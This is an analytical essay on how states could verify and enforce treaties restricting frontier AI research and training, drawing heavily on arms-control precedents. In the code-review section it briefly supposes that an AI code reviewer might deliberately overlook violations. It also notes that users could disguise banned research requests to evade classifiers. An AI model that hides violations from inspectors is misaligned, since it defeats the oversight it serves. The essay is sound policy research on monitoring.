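*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how states could check that others obey a treaty banning some AI research, but leaves open exactly which research to ban. Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a covert project with good security and its own hidden data centre. An established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, would be highly skilled, known to inspectors and generally law-abiding. Rogue academics would have few resources and might act from conviction, and they would probably make progress slowly unless they found an entirely new approach.

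Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, including all three in the last group, prevent violations or encourage compliance rather than verify it.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | interviews with researchers, lie detectors, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, review of research plans and papers |
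| Declared chips | 5 | detecting forbidden experiments, checking training data, allowing only approved models |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | keeping AI that can do AI research from being built or copied |

### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most likely ways to find a covert project. Both are ready to use. The precedent for paying informants is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also protects them from retaliation and lets them stay anonymous.

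The American awards come out of penalties that companies pay. A state running a secret project might never pay a penalty, so a treaty's members would need a separate fund for awards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more to someone in a government laboratory.

The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. Suppose that each member of a project has a 1% chance a year of reporting it, independently of the others. A project of 500 people would then have a 99% chance of exposure within a year, one of 50 people about 40%, and one of ten people less than 10%. The true rate is unknown, and may be lower because a government would choose people it trusted. Replacing researchers with AI agents would weaken this check because fewer people would know about the project. The check would also do little against a rogue academic who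 works alone.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both houses of the US Congress might support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Such a law would help expose violations in the United States, but it would not protect a Chinese engineer, so a treaty would need equivalent protection in both countries.

Intelligence services could look for specialist hiring, AI chip rentals and suspicious communications. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use national technical means of verification and forbade the other to interfere with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects published scientific papers as part of its nuclear checks, and a treaty body could do the same with AI papers. That could expose academics who publish banned work as a protest, but not a secret state project,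 which would publish nothing.

Governments could also run sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project to find researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to supply it. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the facilities they visit. Scher proposes more research on lie detection to make interviews more useful. The CIA requires its employees to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

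### International search warrants

Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search of their offices, files and computers could produce evidence. Police already conduct such searches in ordinary criminal cases. Scher thinks the search warrants would need to be international, because a government might be lenient with its own laboratories, and foreign officials might abuse a right to search them. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search.

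The nearest precedent is again the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No state has used this power since the convention came into force in 1997, so nobody knows how a powerful state would respond to a demand.

A warrant also requires a suspect and an address, so it would work best against a known company or academic whom an informant had already accused. A state with a few hours' warning could remove laptops and delete files much more easily than it could clean up a chemical plant, which is why Scher warns about tip-offs from within the host country.

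### Reviewing code and training

Declared organisations would face closer checks. Under the main proposal, an AI system would read all the code at a high-risk organisation, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, to look for banned work. It could report a finding, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm, without showing the code to a human inspector. Programmers already use automated tools to find errors and security flaws, and newer AI products such as Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot also review code.

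Adapting such tools should be easier than proving that they worked. Inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that the reviewer had run on it. They would also have to trust the reviewer. A clever programmer might trick it or, in a worse case, it might deliberately overlook violations. The companies best able to build a good reviewer are also among those it would inspect. Automated code review might therefore catch careless teams and disobedient employees at law-abiding companies, but it would not find a secret project elsewhere.

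On-site inspectors could supplement compute monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes resident auditors on the same model. Amodei has proposed something similar for safety practices. Outside evaluators would have access like an employee's and could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

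Early experience shows that full access is hard to arrange. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that evaluators are not getting all of the promised access, partly because companies have intellectual property to protect. In its review of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, METR received data on training, compute and unreleased models. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report, and Infobae notes that readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that publishing what is speeding up the company's AI development could show others how to go faster.

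A treaty body's inspectors would face the same problem, although automated reviewers that report only findings could reduce it.

Under another of Scher's checks, developers would submit the code for training on monitored clusters, or at least for runs above some size, and reviewers would look for methods that were not publicly known when the ban began. The check is aimed at a small secret group that tests ideas on hidden chips and then wants to train a large model. The group would prefer to use a big cluster, but most big clusters would be monitored, and it could not use its new method on those if reviewers recognised it.

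Scher names no precedent for this check, but MIRI's draft would already collect the code for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The check would make secret research less valuable, especially if the method helped mainly in large runs, but it would not detect the research. It would not help if the group had enough hidden chips to train the model itself. It could also miss a better selection of training data, because the code might be unchanged. Inspectors could also examine the data, and researchers have proposed ways to verify which data went into a model, but Scher says those methods need more work. The treaty would also have to define which improvements in data are forbidden, perhaps by limiting how much of the data AI models may write.

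### Reading what AI agents write

If AI agents do the research, the evidence is in their prompts, the tools they use and the text they produce. Scher proposes running classifiers on these records to detect banned research. Many companies already screen for prohibited uses of their models, and Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifiers had checked everything the agents did.

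Users might also disguise their requests, for example by presenting a problem with a training algorithm as abstract mathematics, much as people already rephrase harmful requests to get past safeguards. For privacy, some customers pay for services that keep no record of their conversations, and Dean and Larsen's log would leave out those transcripts too.

The classifiers would catch employees of declared companies and academics who hire agents from a cloud service, unless they disguised the work well, but would miss anyone running a downloaded model on private hardware. Because inference can run on relatively few chips, Scher concludes that this check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

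A treaty body could instead let chips run only approved models that cannot do AI research. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and training a model to refuse such work is unreliable. The closest precedent for locking chips this way is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

### Where these checks stop

Code review, training review and inference monitoring cover only monitored chips, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

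Scher (2025), in a talk about MIRI's treaty titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, called the verification of a research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of methods as "a kitchen sink approach". Scher also worried that the United States and China, knowing that an international body would soon monitor their chips, might each set some aside for a secret project and recruit a few top scientists. A long negotiation would give them time to do this.

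Scher's speculative guess is that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly through deterrence. People would fear prison and social stigma, and investors would stop funding the work. Scher thinks the figure depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. Deterrence should work well on companies, which need investors and customers, and on most academics. A researcher whose own government had ordered the work would have little reason to fear its courts, so the guess is least informative about secret state projects.

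### Objections to policing research

Some critics object that a state should not decide which ideas people may investigate. In the United States, a default ban on publishing research would probably be challenged in court under the First Amendment. Scher points out that American law already contains such restrictions. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has no connection to the government.

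The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Bernstein v. United States, a later case about export controls on encryption software, reached an appeals court but also left no binding precedent. Scher's other examples are milder, such as the 2014 American pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which stopped government funding but allowed privately funded researchers to continue.

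These precedents make a research ban less unusual than it sounds, but they are narrower than what MIRI proposes. Few people outside weapons laboratories need to know how to design a bomb, whereas millions of people use machine learning, and the same improvement can serve a hospital, a games company and a frontier AI developer. A ban on AI methods would therefore affect far more legitimate work.

Others fear that Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement described earlier, would lead to surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers this criticism by comparing AI chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the American government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, yet a month's supply of Xanax still costs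 about $14. Plan A would impose similar rules on chip factories, large buyers and data centres, most of which are big companies. The essay concedes that the plan would cause one real loss of freedom by stopping companies from releasing the weights of new models after 2030.

That answer works better for chips than for research. The essay distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it, and illustrates the second with the cocaine ban, which led to drug raids and street searches. Algorithms are more like cocaine than licensed medicines in this respect, because individuals can make them in private and hide them easily. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices where they may not bring phones, and police posing as recruiters. These measures would mostly affect researchers at declared organisations, perhaps tens of thousands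 of them, but the search for undeclared projects could affect anybody with the right skills.

Vague rules make such powers more dangerous. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance, as hospitals do for experiments on people and drug companies do for clinical trials. Researchers would get a decision before starting, so honest researchers could not break the law by accident, and anyone who skipped registration would have trouble claiming a misunderstanding. But officials would still have to predict what a project might lead to, which Scher calls inherently difficult, and cautious officials would refuse many harmless projects.

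Governments might also abuse the system deliberately. For example, an inspector searching a laboratory's messages for banned algorithms could also learn its staff's political opinions. Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research and leaks of secrets among the risks, and says some mechanisms would need extremely careful safeguards, while whistleblower channels pose little danger.

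This worry extends beyond opponents of AI regulation. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants faster technological progress, are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They advise against creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They would target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and would try not to slow the spread of existing AI.

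Their alternative is closer to compute accounting than to a research ban. Governments would decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes dangerous. According to the IFP report on which the recommendations draw, companies that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to safer work or new applications. The state would not have to judge every idea, but somebody would still have to decide which research was risky.

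AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which compares ways of slowing American companies, raises a similar concern. The group argues that a rule based on how risky each company's work is would be ideal if officials applied it well, because it would reward safer methods. But risk is a matter of judgment, so such a rule would be more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Chip-hours are harder to manipulate, though classifying them still takes some judgment.

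In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Reed Albergotti calls some of Plan A's safeguards against cheating "pretty far-out" and thinks the plan depends on political courage that few leaders have. Amodei (2026) favours a slowdown but, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that Anthropic can build it safely. The first argument is much weaker under a treaty that binds China and that both sides can check. thezvi has asked Amodei whether a pause would be desirable if it included everyone.

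## Is monitoring of large runs enough to enforce a treaty?

A monitoring body can report that a state has probably broken the rules, but it cannot make that state stop. Enforcement also requires agreement beforehand on what counts as a breach, evidence that convinces states that did not collect it, warning early enough for a response to do some good, and somebody willing to respond. Arms control has dealt with these requirements for about a century, often with discouraging results.

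### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Mark Daley, who recounts the talks in War on the Rocks (August 2026), points out that the numbers were based on how much doubt each government would accept, not on seismology.

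The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection, and both countries kept testing underground for nearly three decades.

A treaty that covered only large training runs would ban what the parties can see and leave out the small experiments in which researchers find many of their better methods. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty made a similar compromise. It kept radioactive fallout out of the air but did not stop the United States or the Soviet Union from improving their weapons.

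### What other treaties did about hidden violations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Later negotiations on a verification system failed, partly over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Daley notes that the technology made agreement harder, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

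The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, including the short-notice challenge inspections described earlier, but no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. Members suspended its voting rights in 2021 but still did not use the procedure. A state that demands a challenge inspection reveals something about its intelligence sources and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

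Nuclear safeguards come closest to what an AI treaty would need, because inspectors check that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Until the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, including work at a site its inspectors had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

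States that accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol must also declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. This may be the nearest precedent for reporting AI research below a compute threshold. But nuclear work often leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a small AI experiment may leave nothing once the researcher deletes the files.

Detection does not guarantee enforcement. In 1992 the IAEA's samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused further access, and the agency reported it to the UN Security Council in 1993. The country tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

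### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their weapons, even when an arms race leaves both sides poorer, mainly because inspectors who check compliance also see things the other side could use in a war. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

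Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. A deal must be transparent enough to deter cheating, and secure enough that monitoring does not give the watching state too great an advantage. For a deal without inspections, and leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, the first condition is:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right side is what a state expects to gain by cheating. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the effort. On the left, S is the most that the deal can offer for compliance. The state loses S if the monitor detects the effort, which happens with probability τ, or if the effort succeeds and the weapon becomes known.

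Suppose S is 8, G is 26 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, the monitor needs to detect only 11% of unfinished efforts to deter cheating. At a 20% chance it needs to detect 41%, and at 30% it needs 79%. At 40% even perfect detection would not deter cheating, because the effort too often succeeds before anyone can respond. More efficient training methods could make cheating on an AI treaty harder to deter by helping a hidden project succeed sooner.

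History fits the model fairly well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit battleships without inspections because shipyards built them in the open over several years and spies could count them. Talks on armies and aircraft failed. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

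The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the conflict. Washington first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty gave them regular access to one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The sealed rooms and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier would likewise let inspectors check AI developers' compliance without seeing other details. Daley calls this ability "filterability" and considers it unproven against a determined state.

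### How much a warning proves

Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even after it had dismantled its banned weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that both hid weapons work and ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

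Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so that nobody would have to prove what a closed site was doing. Such a rule would help define a breach, but a military data centre might refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to forbidden training.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves this problem out, because its monitor can miss cheating but never accuses an honest state. Real monitors make both mistakes. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a treaty has 200 members, of which 5%, or ten, cheat. Monitoring flags 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the honest members. The probability that a flagged state is cheating is:

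(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

Suppose ten members of a treaty are cheating, and a monitoring system flags eight of them along with 19 honest members, a false alarm rate of 10%. The chance that a flagged state is cheating is then about 30%. Catching all ten cheats would raise that chance only to 34%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 81%. For a treaty that most states obey, reducing false alarms is usually more useful than catching the last few cheats.

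A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, and a third would raise it to 96%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because an honest data centre whose normal work resembles training might set off the same classifier every time. A witness or a shipping record is more likely to add new information.

A 30% chance of cheating would justify questions or a visit, but hardly sanctions, and certainly not an attack on a data centre. A treaty therefore needs inexpensive first steps that do not amount to an accusation, such as routine random inspections. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention involve a public accusation, which may be one reason why no state has used them.

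### Telling permitted from forbidden uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined whether outsiders could tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and how deeply each technology was integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, monitors need closer access, which exposes more secrets if the technology is widely integrated.

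| Uses easy to tell apart? | Widely integrated? | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | long-range missiles since the early 1970s | limits, with many ways to check them |
| yes | yes | warships, aircraft, tanks | limits, checked by intelligence services or restricted inspections |
| no | no | nuclear material, chemical weapons | limits, some with intrusive inspections |
| no | yes | cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites | almost no limits |

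They call the last group a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. The only agreement in that group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

Their prediction is about military uses of AI, though, and a compute treaty would not have to identify those, because it would forbid any training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Large runs need thousands of chips, so, like battleships, they are harder to hide than fermenters. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They think states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

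Small-compute research is much closer to the dead zone, because the same chips and often the same kinds of programs serve many harmless purposes.

A technology can move from one group to another. In the 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed after Moscow rejected inspections. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were larger and of a different design. American intelligence could tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. The "hardwired pause" on training chips, described earlier, aims to create a similar separation in AI.

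Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capability for technologies in the dead zone. States would promise not to use AI for certain attacks, and others would watch for the effects. But they could respond only after the damage was done.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

The compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so an AI treaty would have to keep changing its definition of a breach. Nuclear inspectors have a fairly stable threshold. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better research will not sharply reduce that amount each year.

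A forbidden training run could also take much less time than building a battleship or a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect a missing bomb's worth of unirradiated plutonium within about a month. Under the earlier assumptions for converting FLOP to chips, 100,000 H100s working together could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about seven hours and would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Monthly inspections could prove these breaches only afterwards or near the end of the run, so enforcing a low limit at a large declared site would require continuous monitoring or control over which programs the chips may run.

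Detecting a prohibited training run after it has finished would often be too late. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it, so once a dangerous model existed, a treaty would have to monitor even small clusters.

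The strategic incentives also differ from those behind nuclear treaties, some of which worked because both sides accepted that neither could win a nuclear war. Daley argues that a state has little reason to accept a treaty that removes its lead in AI if it believes that a short lead could become permanent.

The final difference is that AI can help the monitors. It can find patterns in satellite images, power readings and hiring records that analysts would miss, but the same analysis could extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when a state agreed to share it. For example, a long series of reports on chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Daley mainly warns that greater confidence in compliance can therefore make a treaty less acceptable, because the inspected state must also consider what future AI could infer from stored records.

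### What each bargain needs from monitoring

Proposals that look similar would require very different things of a monitoring body. The least demanding would require nothing, because they contain no commitments to verify or enforce. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want officials and engineers to exchange good practice on shared problems, such as cyberattacks, without negotiating commitments.

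Daley examines an agreement that provides only warning. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set size before it began and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. The two countries would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences.

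Monitoring large runs is nearly enough to enforce this agreement. Small experiments would not violate it, and a hidden run slightly above the threshold would give the other side less warning without endangering its security. Monitoring would still become less effective as training methods improved, because a run too small to declare could eventually produce a model the other side did not expect.

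The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a different kind of restraint, described earlier, in which companies that crossed a risk threshold would move chips and staff to other work. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does now. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research.

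The size of training runs would be weak evidence of compliance with a treaty. Within one country, a regulator could demand records of what the chips were used for and fine a company that lied. Rival countries would need verification tools, most of which do not exist yet. The institute recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to test them.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) lists claims that verification tools might prove, for example that chips are only running models rather than training them, or that a model in use is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo, an engineering firm that makes these tools, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

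Plan A, the US-Chinese agreement discussed in earlier sections, relies on control of the chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, in a scenario where the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries continue to develop AI. Both countries would move their chips into licensed data centres that the other could audit, and would raise a shared limit on capabilities at the same time.

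The plan's most unusual feature is that the chips would eventually carry software letting either Washington or Beijing halt their work at any time, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Either government could then respond to a breach without a council vote or sanctions. But the plan does not require approval by several parties, a safeguard that Baker and colleagues want, so one government could threaten to switch off chips that the other's banks and hospitals use, perhaps in a dispute over Taiwan. That risk would give both governments a reason to keep some chips outside the system.

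Even with the chips under control, the plan would work only for a limited time. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Hidden chips and better algorithms would also gradually weaken the agreement. If a university's computers could train a dangerous model, two states that did not trust each other could no longer rely on a deal. The plan's designers therefore want to use the delay to make AI safe within a decade or two.

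MIRI's draft treaty requires the most of monitors, who would have to show that nobody was carrying out a forbidden run, hiding a cluster or doing restricted research. The treaty would also have to work worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese halt without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. The coalition enforcing the treaty would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a dangerous project if those failed.

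| Bargain | What monitoring must show | Are checks on large runs enough? | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning (Daley) | no undeclared large run | nearly, while the threshold is up to date | consequences agreed beforehand |
| Pacing (IFP) | what chips are used for | no | incentives or penalties, mainly national |
| Plan A | where almost all chips are and what they run | no | either country halts the chips |
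| Full halt (MIRI) | no forbidden runs, hidden clusters or restricted research | no | export controls, sanctions, disruption |

Governments could start preparing before choosing between these designs. Barnett argues that slowing AI, steering it and stopping it require much the same monitoring equipment. He concedes that the equipment matters less for governments that want only legal liability or company reports.

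### The case that no treaty can hold

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat. They expect courts to make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also argue that a general slowdown would help China catch up in advanced models and chips, where it is behind. They want the United States to deny its rivals the technology and develop AI as quickly as possible.

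Dodge and Hochberg's argument about the courts is strongest against treaties that leave enforcement to each country. Plan A also assumes that China would cheat as much as it could, so it calls for auditors and a way to halt the chips. Dodge and Hochberg reply that effective verification is impossible because commercial models are secret. They may be right about checks on what a model can do, but counting chips does not require access to a model.

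Their historical argument is harder to answer. The Allies knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing that would have stopped it. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, also had a poor record of compliance. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, adds that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. Better monitoring would not remove that reluctance, though evidence that other states could check for themselves would leave fewer excuses for inaction.

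Denying China the technology would also be hard to enforce, because the United States would need to know where its chips went. Smugglers had already taken several hundred thousand of them to China by the end of 2025. The two camps also disagree about the main danger. Dodge and Hochberg worry mainly about what a rival would do with advanced AI, so they count an American lead as success. Scher and colleagues fear that any developer could lose control of it, so they think a lead would only change which developer causes the disaster.

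If leaders came to share that second fear, they might also become more willing to enforce a treaty. Barnett expects that a government worried enough to restrain its own companies would be worried enough to act against violators elsewhere. This is plausible, but a government can become less worried, or less willing to act, during a treaty that lasts decades. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can also make rivals more willing to sign. Rivals who had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive inspections.

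### Why waiting could narrow the options

In his paper, Barnett examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He identifies 15 developments that could make restraint impossible or much harder, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| almost impossible | more efficient methods; new approaches to AI; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of models that can spread by themselves |
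| difficult | chips that nobody can track; more chip makers; training across scattered sites; failed research limits; an economy that depends on AI; a less US- and China-centred world |
| reversible | tricks that defeat chip monitoring; company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence |

The last row contains most of the political obstacles that make a treaty look hopeless today. Technical changes are harder to undo, because researchers will still know the methods. The developments also reinforce one another. For example, each gain in efficiency is more dangerous when there are more untracked chips.

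Barnett's most important claim is that nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance. Developers do not know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore wants governments to act early, for example by requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chip-making equipment away from countries unlikely to cooperate, funding monitoring research, and exchanging information with China about data centres and AI progress.

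There is also a case for waiting, because tools for checking chips are still prototypes and a treaty signed now might lock in methods that states could fool. The Institute for Progress warns that slowing AI would also delay its benefits, including cures for diseases. Barnett's measures partly address this objection because they prepare for restraint without imposing it, and he expects them to cost relatively little.

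Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, so that chips stay in a few places that are easy to track. But universities and start-ups would then depend on a handful of large companies for their computing.
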